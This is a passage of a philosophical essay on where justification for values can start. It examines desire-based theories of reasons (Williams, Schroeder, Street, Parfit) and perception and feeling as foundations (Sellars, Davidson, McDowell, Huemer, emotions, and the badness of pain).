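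### Williams and the petrol

The British philosopher Bernard Williams set aside whether what people desire is good and asked when a person has a reason to do something. In *Internal and external reasons*, he distinguished two interpretations of the claim that a person has a reason to act. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the act would serve some motive the person has. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are.

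A person's motives make up what Bernard Williams calls their subjective motivational set, which can include not only cravings but also loyalties, emotional habits, long-term projects and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. These motives need not be selfish. For example, someone who wants strangers not to suffer has an internal reason not to hurt them.

Not every desire supplies a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why he did, and show that he acted rationally given what he believed. But Williams says that he had no reason to drink it and only thought he had. On his view, a person can also have reasons she is unaware of, because a fact she has not learned may bear closely on something she wants.

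Deliberation can change her reasons in other ways. She may find a cheaper or more pleasant way to get what she wants, or see that she can satisfy two desires by pursuing one first. If she wants an entertaining evening, she has to decide what would count as one. She may also vividly imagine getting what she wants and stop wanting it. In later work, Williams summed up his condition by saying that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has.

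His case against external reasons turns on Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to enlist. Suppose his family say that he has a reason to enlist all the same. Williams's argument, on the usual reading, runs roughly as follows:

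- If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
- The family's claim could not explain Owen's enlisting by itself, because it is supposed to be true even while he is unmoved. Owen would have to believe it.
- His family's moving speeches might cause him both to believe it and to want to enlist. Someone who believes in external reasons needs more than this, namely that Owen should acquire the motive because he has considered the matter correctly.
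- So the claim must imply that if Owen deliberated rationally he would come to want to enlist, whatever he wanted at the start.
- But he has no motive from which he could reason his way to wanting it. If he had one, he would have an internal reason already.

Williams argues that claims about external reasons are very probably all false. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* finds weaknesses in four versions of the standard interpretation of this argument, and proposes that philosophers have widely misunderstood the argument.

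John McDowell, in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), objected to the demand that Owen reach the new motive by deliberating. People often come to appreciate things through upbringing or something like a conversion, and they may then see correctly what they could not have argued themselves into seeing. If McDowell is right, an external reason could exist even though no reasoning from Owen's present motives would lead to it. This would still leave unexplained what makes the convert's new view correct and the old one mistaken, since a conversion can also replace a correct view with a mistaken one.

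Williams thinks that many criticisms of an unmoved person still apply without external reasons. A man with no motive to spare the stranger is cruel, and things would be better if he cared. But on this view, others cannot honestly call him irrational, and suggesting it by talking of his "reasons" is bluff. Hurting the stranger can still be wrong, but the tormentor may have no reason to stop.

Williams holds that a person has a reason to act only if a sound route of deliberation leads to the action from a motive they already have. This necessary condition can rule reasons out, but it cannot establish that a person has one. For that he also needs the converse, that a motive and a sound route from it are enough, which his examples take for granted. His account also relies on more than desire, because the word "sound" is normative and separates good deliberation from bad. Williams does not try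 to reduce it to psychology, and he says that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* treats the notion of a sound route as the place to attack him. An appeal to intuitions about particular cases does not convince anyone who lacks them, whereas a fault in the notion of soundness would make the doctrine fail on its own terms.

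### Schroeder's dancers

The American philosopher Mark Schroeder tries to do without the normative premise in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007). In his opening example, Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Their desires explain the difference. According to the Humean theory of reasons, desires explain all reasons in the way they explain Ronnie's.

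Schroeder favours a definition on which a fact is a reason for a person to do something if the fact helps to explain why her doing it would promote something she desires. For example, Ronnie desires to dance. The fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him to go, because it helps to explain why going would promote his dancing.

On this account, the desire is a background condition. It must be present for the fact to be a reason, but it is not part of the reason. Schroeder compares it to the conditions a person must meet to be president of the United States, which are not parts of the president. This fits how people usually think. A woman wondering whether to help the stranger thinks about his pain, and hardly ever about her own desire that he not suffer. His pain can be her reason even if it would not be one without that desire.

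In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2010) proposes that being in the right psychological state is "just what it is to have a reason". If the two are identical, as water and H2O are, no further premise is needed to connect them. He rejects explaining Ronnie's reason with a bridge premise, a more basic, general reason to do whatever satisfies one's desires, because no desire could explain that basic reason without incoherence. On that view, at least one reason would not come from desire.

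The most familiar complaint is that the theory allows too few reasons. If torturing children is wrong, there must be a reason for Liz not to do it, even if she cares nothing for morality or other people's pain. Schroeder replies that several desires can each make the same fact a reason. Susan wants coffee and also wants to discuss an idea with colleagues. Each desire makes the coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost one of the desires. Perhaps some fact about torture is a reason for everyone not to torture because any desire would be enough to make it one.

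This requires that behaving morally promote nearly every desire at least slightly, and Schroeder argues that very slight promotion is enough to give someone a reason. Suppose you want to get home by six and can take either of two equally pretty roads. The first gives you an even chance of arriving in time, and the second is certain to make you late. You have some reason to take the first road, and you still would if the chance were one in a hundred.

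But if a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough, people have reasons to do almost anything. In Schroeder's best-known example, your car contains iron, so if you want iron in your diet, you have a reason to eat your car. The objection is that the theory creates too many reasons. Schroeder replies that the reason to eat your car exists but weighs almost nothing. People easily mistake a reason for no reason at all when it is too weak to be worth mentioning.

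For the answer to work, Schroeder has to reject what he calls Proportionalism, the thesis that a reason's weight increases with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the act promotes that desire. If Proportionalism were true, an intense craving for iron would give someone a weighty reason to eat the car. Liz would also have only a very weak reason not to torture children, because not torturing them barely promotes anything she wants. Schroeder instead offers a Recursive View, on which the weight of a reason depends on further reasons for giving it weight.

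Critics have concentrated on this part of the theory. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2014) finds problems of vacuity in Schroeder's account of weight, and others that would remain even if those were fixed. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that anyone who derives reasons from desires ought to keep Proportionalism, the intuitive view for them to hold. The dispute matters for values because, even if every desire gives everyone some reason not to torture children, Liz may still have stronger reasons to torture them. To conclude that she ought not to, Schroeder must show that her reason against torture is weighty, and neither the definition of a reason nor the claim about slight promotion shows this.

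### Street's coherent Caligula

The philosopher Sharon Street starts from people's judgements about what they have reason to do. She defends a version of constructivism, the view that normative truths are determined by what follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. On her version, a fact is a reason for someone if their judgement that it is a reason would survive scrutiny by the standards set by their other judgements about reasons, together with the non-normative facts.

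What follows from a standpoint depends partly on what valuing is. Suppose a woman says she has conclusive reason to be in Rome tomorrow and knows she must buy a ticket to get there, but sees no reason to buy one. Street would say that she has not really judged that she must be in Rome. On Street's view, the demand that people take the necessary means to their ends is part of having ends, not a separate moral or rational principle. The theory is Humean because it holds that no particular values follow from valuing as such, whereas Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that some do.

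Street therefore does not need to derive normative conclusions from purely descriptive premises when reasoning from inside a person's standpoint. Someone who values her friends' company already takes it to be a reason for acting, so her further conclusions rest on a normative premise she accepts. The regress of reasons ends at whatever she values after reflection. If she sets aside all her values at once and asks whether any of them is right, she has no values left to judge them by.

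Street tests this against an ideally coherent Caligula, a character she takes from Allan Gibbard. This Caligula values torturing other people above everything else. He knows all the non-normative facts, makes no logical errors, and has no other value that would count against torture. On Street's theory, torture is valuable for him, and he has most reason to torture people. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory, but Street accepts the result in her essay *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.

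One of her reasons is that such a being would be very unlike any human. An actual torturer almost certainly has other values, such as friendship or a wish to be able to justify himself to somebody, and these may well give him reasons to stop that he does not recognise. Readers who recoil at the theory's verdict may be imagining an ordinary cruel man with those values. She thinks it is much less surprising that Caligula has no reason to stop once they imagine him as he is supposed to be, more like a visitor from another planet.

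Her acceptance also doesn't change what other people should do. Their own values give them excellent reasons to condemn Caligula, lock him up and protect his victims. She gives up only the claim that he is mistaken about his reasons.

The observation about actual torturers shows that the theory will seldom have an unwelcome consequence, but the consequence is no less unwelcome when it does. The Space Cannibals *are* visitors from another planet, and someone who thought them mistaken before hearing Street's defence could still think so afterwards. The theory does answer part of Obert's argument about the pill that would make him want to murder, since his present values give him every reason to refuse it. But if the pill made him fully coherent in his new values, Street would have to say that the new Obert had reason to murder, which the old Obert would deny.

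### Parfit on agony and Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit attacked desire-based theories with cases in which people harm only themselves, so his objection does not rely on moral feeling about victims, as the Caligula case might. In his agony argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), a man knows that a future event will put him in agony. Even after ideal deliberation, he has no desire to avoid it, and the agony would not frustrate any of his other aims. If all reasons depend on a person's present motives, he has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thinks he clearly does have one, and concludes that some reasons do not depend on present motives.

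One reply is that agony is by definition something people want to stop, so the man will certainly want it to stop when it comes. But he does not have that desire yet. If a theory starts from present desires, the later desire counts only if he now cares about what he will want later, and the case stipulates that he doesn't. A defender could add the premise that everyone has reason to take their future desires into account. But people would have that reason whatever they now want, and such theories are supposed to do without reasons of that kind. Parfit himself traces the man's reason to avoid the agony to what agony is like.

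Another reply is that no such person exists, but Parfit's case only needs to be possible. The theories he attacks are about what makes something a reason, so they imply something about this man whether or not he exists. Someone who accepts the verdict on Caligula could also accept that such a strange being has no reason to avoid his own agony. Schroeder might be able to say that the man has a very weak reason, if avoiding agony promotes some other desire of his a little.

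In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit had earlier described a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Offered a choice between mild pain on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He does not believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will suffer it, and when Tuesday comes he minds his pain in the ordinary way. Parfit holds that the man's indifference is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. The man has no false beliefs and need not contradict himself, so if Parfit is right, a desire can be irrational because of what it is a desire for.

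Street replies that the example is hard to judge until it is clear what happens at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post critical of her, explains her first interpretation. On this interpretation, the man's preferences change when Tuesday arrives, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled the operation. On Monday he might hide the telephone so that he can't cancel on Tuesday. He looks more like two people fighting over one body than one person with an unusual preference, and that may be why he seems irrational.

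On the other interpretation, the man is equally indifferent on the day itself. He lies on the operating table with sensations that would torment anyone else and does not mind them. He is very strange, but it is no longer obvious that he has harmed himself, or that "agony" is the right word for what he feels. Street thinks that readers who clearly imagine this coherent character have little ground for saying he is wrong.

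Street's diagnosis of the first case raises a difficulty for her theory. If what the man has reason to do on Monday depends on what he values on Monday, his regret on Tuesday gives him no reason to cancel the operation unless he already cares about that regret. The conflict between his selves is a fault in *him* only if his reasons belong to his whole life and not to a single day. That is plausible, but a man who coherently cared only about the present day would reject it, and Street would then have to show that his own values commit him to it.

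### A bridge premise or an identity

A defender of desire has two ways to get from a want to a reason. The first is to add the bridge premise that people have reason to get what they want. The sceptic about the regress will ask what supports this premise. A further desire cannot, since a woman who wants to get what she wants would need the same premise to turn *that* want into a reason. The premise also seems harmless when applied to a desire for coffee, but it covers the tormentor's desire to hurt the stranger too. Someone who makes an exception for cruel desires is relying on a judgement that cruelty is bad, and desire was supposed to ground such judgements. The second way is to use the premise in the defence of Mill, that appearances are evidence. This premise is less demanding, but it leaves open which desires are misleading.

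The alternative is to identify reasons with facts about desire, as Schroeder does. Street's theory makes a similar claim about what people would value on reflection, though she begins with judgements that are already about reasons. If reasons are facts of this kind, no bridge is needed. Moore would object instead that someone can know that the tormentor wants to hurt the stranger, and that a dark street would help him do it, and still ask whether the darkness counts in favour of anything. Schroeder can answer that true identities are not always obvious. But he has to defend this one by showing that it explains people's reasons better than rival theories do, and cases such as Liz and Caligula are part of the evidence.

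A theory that identifies reasons with desires gives the woman who believes that hurting the stranger is wrong a real reason to leave him alone, because she wants others not to suffer. But the theory does not guarantee that the man tormenting the stranger has any reason to stop, or a strong enough one. She could argue that he does by adding the premise that anyone's suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it. That premise is a value, and its truth would not depend on whether he wanted the suffering to end.

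## Perception and feeling as the starting point

A woman who sees a man tormenting a stranger usually judges that he is doing wrong without first consulting her desires. It just seems wrong to her, or it horrifies her. She doesn't have to work this out, just as she doesn't have to work out that the sky is blue. If "it looks blue" supports "it is blue", perhaps "it seems wrong" supports "it is wrong" in the same way, and the regress of reasons can end in how things seem. Obert relies on this comparison in Yudkowsky's dialogue. But it is far from obvious how an experience supports even a belief about colour.

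### Sellars and the neckties

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given. By "the given" he meant experiences that justify other beliefs but whose own standing doesn't depend on anything else the person knows. This is narrower than a person's starting points in general. Sellars accepted that people see that things are so without inferring it.

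The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* reconstructs, is a dilemma. Either an experience has conceptual content, meaning that it represents something as being the case, or it does not. A bare sensation of blue has no conceptual content. It is neither true nor false, so nothing follows from it and it cannot support a belief. Seeing *that the tie is blue* has conceptual content and can support a belief, but Sellars argues that it counts as knowledge only in someone who knows many other things. So no experience can support other beliefs without depending on other knowledge.

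His best-known example is about John, who sells neckties and has only looked at them in daylight. After his shop gets electric lighting, he offers a customer a green tie. The customer takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, but admits this would be a strange sort of change. Eventually he learns to say that the tie looks green, and that the customer should take it outside and see.

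Sellars argues that someone who says "It looks green" reports the same kind of experience as someone who says "I see that it is green", but withholds endorsement of the claim that the tie is green. To understand "looks green", John must already understand "is green", and to understand "is green" he must know in what light he can tell the colour of a tie. For Sellars, then, how the tie looks is not a safer and more basic kind of fact from which John can work out its colour.

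Sellars adds that an observation is knowledge only if the observer knows that reports like hers are reliable signs of what they report. This appears to start a new regress, because she could have learned this only from earlier observations. He replies that a child first acquires the habit of saying "green" when green things are present, before she knows that anything is green. Later, when she has enough other concepts, she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that her reports are reliable. Sellars holds that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, so he thinks it is a mistake to analyse knowledge in purely non-normative terms.

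The dilemma applies to the woman watching the tormentor. Suppose her experience is only a feeling of nausea. Spoiled food could cause the same feeling, and by itself it supports the belief that the man is doing wrong no more than it supports any other belief. Suppose instead that it strikes her that the man is doing wrong. This experience could support her belief, but only given other things she knows. She must know that he is not a surgeon resetting a broken leg or an actor rehearsing a scene. On Sellars's view, she must also know that when something strikes her as wrong in conditions like these, it usually is wrong.

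That last piece of knowledge is harder to get about wrongness than about colour. John can ask other people what colour the tie is, and he knows that ties do not change colour when someone carries them outdoors. The woman can check that she is calm and well informed, that she has nothing to gain, and that other people in that condition agree with her. But the Space Cannibals also agree with one another when they are calm and well informed. A colour-blind man can discover that other people see a difference he cannot, because they sort unlabelled ties the same way every time. If the Cannibals tested humans like this, they would learn that humans reliably pick out killings, but not that killing is wrong.

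Sellars has not refuted every possible version of the given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he argues case by case, without a complete list of candidates. His argument, as reconstructed there, also includes the undefended premise that an experience which presupposes other knowledge depends on that knowledge for its justification. Someone could deny this premise. A man has to learn what a violin sounds like before he can hear that one is playing next door, but perhaps he needed that learning only to have the experience, and the experience now supports his belief on its own.

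### Whether only a belief can support a belief

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, held that only a belief can count as a reason for another belief. In the central passage, which Howard-Snyder quotes in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, Davidson says that because sensations are not beliefs, their relation to beliefs can only be causal, not logical. He thinks that explaining what caused a belief does not justify it. On this view, the woman's horror explains why she condemns the man but gives her no reason to.

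Davidson concluded that a belief is justified by cohering with a person's other beliefs. The usual objection is that even ridiculous beliefs can cohere, and he answered that most of what anyone believes must be true. An interpreter can make sense of a stranger's words only by supposing that the stranger is mostly right about the things around them, so we could not recognise a creature whose beliefs were mostly false as having beliefs at all. Davidson later argued similarly that people who understand one another must share many values, but they can still disagree about a particular value. The Cannibals agree with humans about promises, oaths and nearly all matters of fact, and humans can understand them when they say that killing is fun.

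Howard-Snyder objects that nobody who thinks experiences justify beliefs has ever said that causing a belief is enough to justify it. These philosophers always add a condition, such as that the experience makes the belief likely to be true, or that the truth of the belief best explains the experience. Howard-Snyder also argues that something can make a belief more likely to be true without being true or false itself. In his example, his wife pinches him playfully, he feels a little pain, and he believes that he feels pain. The feeling is not a belief and is neither true nor false, but given the feeling, his belief is almost certain to be true.

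The pinch is a good answer to Davidson, but horror at cruelty is a different case. Pain makes the belief "I feel pain" true, and the woman's horror makes it true that she feels horror, but it does not make the man's act wrong. Her horror makes it likely that the act is wrong only if acts that cause such horror are usually wrong, and a critic will ask why anyone should think they are.

The philosopher John McDowell rejects Davidson's view in another way, by denying that perceptual experience is mere sensation. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018), he holds that an experience in which something looks red already contains the thought that it is red. In Howard-Snyder's summary, people take in facts when they perceive and affirm them when they believe. The experience can then be a reason for the belief because the two have the same content. McDowell accepts that having such an experience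 depends on other knowledge. In *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?* (2019), he argues that Sellars was attacking only traditional empiricism, which holds that experience yields knowledge without presupposing any, and not the idea that experience can justify beliefs.

McDowell also distinguishes responding to a reason from responding to it *as* a reason. An animal that runs from a predator has a good reason to run but cannot ask whether it should be inclined to run. Similarly, a baby that cries when it hears a scream responds to something bad without judging it to be bad. An adult can ask whether her horror is called for, and the horror figures in her thinking as a reason only when she does.

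If McDowell's account works for wrongness as it does for colour, the woman may see that the man is wronging the stranger, and the fact she sees is her reason. But she can see that fact only if there is such a fact. A Cannibal would say he sees that the killing is splendid. McDowell can say that the Cannibal sees no such fact, but the Cannibal would say the same about the woman.

### Seemings and prejudice

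Michael Huemer thinks that people may trust how things seem before they have shown that seemings are reliable. His principle of phenomenal conservatism holds that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, provided there is no defeater. A defeater is information that removes this justification, such as the news that a shop's electric light changes how colors look. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Huemer applies the principle to moral intuitions, which he regards as a kind of appearance. James Pryor defended a similar view, limited to perception, in "The Skeptic and the Dogmatist" (2000). For Pryor, someone who seems to see her hands is justified in believing that she has hands without first ruling out that she is dreaming.

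These philosophers deny the assumption in Sellars's dilemma that an experience's justification depends on whatever the experience presupposes. The woman needs the concept of wrongness before anything can seem wrong to her, but on Huemer's view she does not need evidence that her moral seemings are reliable. Huemer argues that if the demand for such evidence applied generally, nobody could meet it. People would need a reason to trust sight, another to trust memory and another to trust reasoning, and they could not produce any of these without relying on sight, memory or reasoning. He also argues that anyone who rejects phenomenal conservatism does so because it seems false to them, and so relies on a seeming.

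This second argument shows at most that everyone has to rely on some seemings, not that every kind of seeming deserves trust. A gambler may begin by trusting his hunches about horses and learn from the results that they are worthless. Nothing like a race result could show whether moral seemings are reliable, because they can be checked only against other moral seemings and whatever the person knows about the facts. Memory is somewhat similar, since nobody can check a memory without remembering something, yet few people conclude that they should stop trusting memory.

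A more troubling objection concerns where seemings come from. Peter Markie imagined two prospectors looking at the same nugget. It seems to be gold to one because he has learned to recognise gold, and to the other because he badly wants to find some. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she then takes that look as evidence that he is angry. If a seeming always gives some justification, the wishful prospector is as justified as the expert, and Jill gains justification for her suspicion from an appearance that the suspicion itself produced.

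Prejudice produces moral seemings in the same way. Suppose a man raised among bigots sees an interracial couple holding hands, and it seems wrong to him. According to phenomenal conservatism, he has some justification for believing that it is wrong, unless there is a defeater. Huemer can reply that there nearly always is one. The man has probably met people who disagree with him and know more about such couples than he does, and he could notice that his feelings suit the interests of his own group. Some philosophers would also count an evolutionary explanation of a moral seeming as a possible defeater. But a man who grew up in an isolated village might have none of this information, and he would then be justified.

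Huemer could accept this result, because whether a belief is reasonable depends on how things look to the person who holds it, and the villager is doing the best he can with what he has. But then the Cannibals are justified too, since killing for fun seems fine to them and they have no defeater either, except perhaps that humans disagree. The woman has the same problem with the Cannibals. This is close to Sextus's complaint about bare assumptions.

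Siegel draws a different lesson from the case of Jill: an experience loses some or all of its power to justify a belief if an unjustified belief produced it. This gives the right result for the bigot, but it also means that the origin of a seeming can affect whether someone's belief is justified even if they know nothing about that origin. The woman's seeming would also lose justifying power if an unjustified belief produced it, and she cannot rule that out just by noticing how wrong the torment seems.

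### Values and colours

The comparison with colour might also make it less mysterious what there is to perceive. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), agreed that people talk as though values were part of the world, but thought they were mistaken. He argued that objective values would be very odd, because merely knowing about them would have to move people to act, and nothing else in the world is like that. In his reply, *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell accepts Mackie's description of ordinary evaluative thought as a sensitivity to aspects of the world, but rejects the claim that it is in error.

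A secondary quality can be explained only by mentioning the experiences it produces. On the traditional account, a tomato is red if it is disposed to look red to normal people in normal light. Its redness is essentially connected to human vision, but the tomato is still red in the dark, and someone who calls it green is mistaken. McDowell suggests that values are real in a similar way. They would make no sense to creatures without feelings, but a person can still be wrong about them.

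McDowell thinks the comparison fails at one important point, because a red thing *causes* people to have a certain experience, whereas something of value *merits* a certain attitude. His example is danger. A dangerous thing merits fear, whether or not people tend to fear it. People fear harmless spiders, and often don't fear cars, which are dangerous. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarises the resulting view as the claim that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents.

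Suppose everybody took the pill from Yudkowsky's dialogue, which makes cruelty delightful to them. Cruelty would stop being wrong if wrongness were a disposition to horrify normal people and "normal" meant whatever people were like at the time. But if wrongness is a matter of meriting horror, cruelty would still be as wrong as before, and people would have lost the ability to notice. Obert wanted to say this, and McDowell's view lets him say it without making wrongness entirely independent of human feeling.

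In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Elijah Millgram objects in verse to the comparison between values and secondary qualities. He observes that there is always some distance between a coloured thing and the person looking at it, so anyone can change its colour by painting over it. If values were secondary qualities, people should be able to change them in the same way, yet no coating would make a cruel act kind by changing how it strikes people. McDowell's word "merits" seems to block this objection, because a coating that stopped people from being horrified would not stop the act from meriting horror. But relying on "merits" means giving up the part of the comparison that made values seem ordinary.

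"Merits" is itself a normative word. The British philosopher David Wiggins, who defends a similar view in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), admits that he cannot define value in terms of feelings, because the feelings have to be the appropriate ones. Rossi and Tappolet also doubt that anyone could explain admiration without mentioning the admirable. Following Wiggins, they treat the link between values and fitting emotions as an elucidation, in which each helps explain the other and neither comes first. This may be a good account of how evaluative concepts work, but it does not help someone who hoped to derive values from feelings described without any evaluation.

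We can only answer someone who asks whether cruelty really merits horror by making more evaluative judgements. The woman might say that horror is fitting because the stranger is in pain and has done nothing to deserve it. The Cannibals think the same scene merits applause. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a tension in McDowell's position here. On one interpretation, McDowell vindicates realism about values but does not answer Mackie, and on another he answers Mackie but puts the realism at risk. McDowell replies that a world in which humans lack the capacity to recognise values is no counterexample to the claim that good things are things we would desire. This reply is consistent, but it lets him disqualify anyone who disagrees by saying they lack the capacity, and the Cannibals could disqualify humans in the same way.

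The British philosopher Simon Blackburn worries that treating value judgements as perceptions makes people complacent about their own sensibilities. According to *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005), he classes moral judgements as outputs of the mind, more like desires than like inputs such as beliefs and perceptions. One of his examples is men who see certain women as "cute". To criticise them, he thinks, one has to separate what they notice about the women from their attitude to it, and then ask whether the attitude is a good one. If the men are simply perceiving cuteness, the criticism is hard to state. McDowell can answer that the women do not merit the response. But to establish that, a critic has to do more than consult the men's sensibility, since by that standard the women do merit it.

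### Emotions as perceptions

Some philosophers think people perceive values through their emotions. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that to be afraid of a dog is to perceive it as fearsome, and Sabine Döring has also defended a perceptual theory of emotions. On such a theory, horror itself presents the torment as horrible, rather than being a bodily sensation followed by a judgement, so it avoids the first half of Sellars's dilemma.

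People do not choose their emotions or perceptions, and both can be mistaken about their objects. Both can also persist when a person knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a man may still fear a spider he knows is harmless. If his fear were just the judgement that the spider is dangerous, he would be contradicting himself, and he does not seem to be. The perceptual theory's explanation is that the spider appears dangerous to him although he believes it is not.

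Bennett Helm noticed that the explanation misses a difference between fear and visual illusion. There seems to be something irrational about fearing a spider that one knows to be harmless, but not about seeing the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal. People try to talk themselves out of such fears, whereas they don't try to talk themselves out of the illusion. This suggests that a person endorses his fear in some way that he does not endorse the look of the lines.

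Critics such as Michael Brady have developed a related objection, that emotions need reasons and perceptions don't. If someone sees a blue tie, we can ask what caused her to see it as blue, but not what her reasons were. If she is horrified, we can ask for her reasons, and she will mention the stranger's screams and the man's laughter. If it turns out that the man is a dentist and the laughter came from a television next door, her horror is no longer reasonable. Its justification therefore seems to depend on what she knows about the scene. If so, her horror does not end the regress of reasons, because someone who asks what supports her belief that the act is wrong will be told first about the horror and then about the screams, and will then ask why screams merit horror.

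A defender of the perceptual theory could reply that the woman has to hear the screams to be horrified, just as she has to see the notes on a page to read a tune. On this view, the screams give her access to the value, but she does not infer it from them. This is a fair description of how horror usually works. But a person can be *unjustified* in being horrified, if she has jumped to conclusions about the dentist, whereas no one can be unjustified in seeing a tie as blue. Jill's experience of Jack's face may be an exception, if Siegel is right, but an emotion that resembles her experience is not a good place for a justification to stop.

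Even if emotions need reasons, they can still be useful evidence. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may be responding to signs she could not list, and she would be foolish to ignore the feeling. Brady thinks emotions are valuable largely because they hold a person's attention on something and so prompt her to look for the reasons. Once she has found those reasons, they can support her belief without the emotion.

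### The badness of pain

Pain seems to leave less room for error than horror, which can be misplaced because it is about something other than itself. A tie that looks green may be blue, but a sensation that feels painful is painful. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), argues that badness is part of what pain feels like, and that people get their concept of badness from such experiences. If she is right, someone in agony experiences its badness directly, without having to infer it or trust an impression that might mislead her.

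Neil Sinhababu, in *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*, argues for relying on this kind of evidence and little else. People disagree so widely about morality that most of the ways they form moral beliefs must be unreliable. But looking inward at one's own experience is fairly reliable. Someone who imagines lemon yellow can tell that it is bright, and Sinhababu thinks someone who attends to pleasure can tell in the same way that it is good. He concludes that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad, and that other claims about value lack comparable support.

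Sellars's dilemma also applies to pain. Even the philosophers Sellars attacked admitted that a baby can feel pain before it has the concept it needs to know that it feels pain. Believing "this is bad" requires a further concept. Howard-Snyder's pinch example shows how a feeling can make "I feel pain" almost certain, because the belief is about the feeling itself. The feeling would do the same for "this is bad" only if badness were one of the things felt. A sceptic may say that introspection reveals an unpleasant sensation and a strong wish for it to stop, and that the person adds the judgement that it is bad. Moore would say that it makes sense to ask whether what is unpleasant is bad. Rawlette could reply that this question does not seem very open to anyone in agony.

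Pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, makes it possible to test the claim that badness is part of how pain feels. The physicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described it in the 1920s, and in 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six cases in people with damage that included the insula, a region folded deep within the brain's surface. These patients say they feel pain and can tell a sharp pain from a dull one, but they do not mind it. Some smile or laugh when a doctor pricks or pinches them, and they may not pull their hand away.

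If the patients' reports are accurate, a sensation can be pain without being bad for the person who has it. That refutes the simplest version of the claim, that the bare sensation is bad. Rawlette and Sinhababu can say that the badness belongs to the unpleasantness that usually comes with the sensation, which these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, took the condition to show that the sensation and the unpleasantness are separable components of pain. So the cases show that the word "pain" covers more than one thing, but they do not refute the view that felt unpleasantness is bad.

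It is less clear what the missing component is. If unpleasantness is a further feeling, Rawlette's view is still tenable. If a sensation is unpleasant only because the person wants it to stop, its badness depends on a desire, as in theories that ground value in desire. Colin Klein has a third explanation, which is that asymbolic patients have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. He points out that they also fail to react to painless threats, such as a blow aimed at the face. On his account, pain ordinarily matters to people because they care about their bodies, and someone who attended only to the sensation would not find the badness in it. Street's man on the operating table, who did not mind his Tuesday sensations, may resemble a real patient.

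Suppose, however, that the woman does know from her own case that agony is bad. She has never felt the stranger's agony, but she can reasonably believe that it is like hers, since he has a similar body and screams as she would. This inference needs no moral premise. If she learned from her own experience that a certain kind of feeling is bad, then that feeling is bad wherever it occurs, including in him. If she learned only that her agony was bad *for her*, she can conclude that his is bad for him, but it remains open why that should matter to her or to the man tormenting him. Sayre-McCord's question about whether the cake itself looks good, or *her* having it, comes up again here.

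The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), favoured the first alternative. He thought that a person in severe pain can ignore the fact that it is hers and still find it just as dreadful, and that she objects to the experience itself, whoever has it. This is a plausible description of agony, which leaves little attention for thinking about whose it is. But not thinking of the pain as one's own is different from perceiving that it would be equally bad in someone else. Henry Sidgwick saw in the nineteenth century that an egoist who says his happiness is good absolutely can be pressed to admit that other people's is good too, but that this argument fails against an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness.

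Felt pain could nevertheless give a Cannibal the same evidence about value as a human, which the other experiences could not. The Cannibals do not share human horror at killing, but nothing in Yudkowsky's story suggests that they enjoy being hurt. If agony reveals itself as bad, a Cannibal's own experience gives him a reason to regret what his victims feel. He could insist that his pain is bad only for him, but his experience does not obviously support that claim either.

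The evidence also extends to pleasure, as Sinhababu intends. If attending to an experience shows that the stranger's pain is bad, it equally shows that the tormentor's fun is good. Most people think that hurting a stranger for fun is wrong however much fun it is, and that the fun makes it worse. Someone who relies only on felt pleasure and pain has to conclude that the act is wrong because the pain is much greater than the fun. If enough spectators enjoyed it too, the total pleasure might outweigh the pain. To say that their pleasure should not count, she would need a judgement about cruelty, which she cannot get from the feelings alone.

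## Shared human nature as the starting point

Pain might give a Cannibal and a human the same evidence about value, because both feel it. Humans have much more in common with one another. Nearly everyone resents being hurt on purpose, and hardly anyone could live long without other people's help. Some philosophers conclude from facts like these that certain human commitments are so basic that they need no justification. Others conclude that human nature sets a standard of goodness, so that a cruel person is defective in much the way that a lame horse is.

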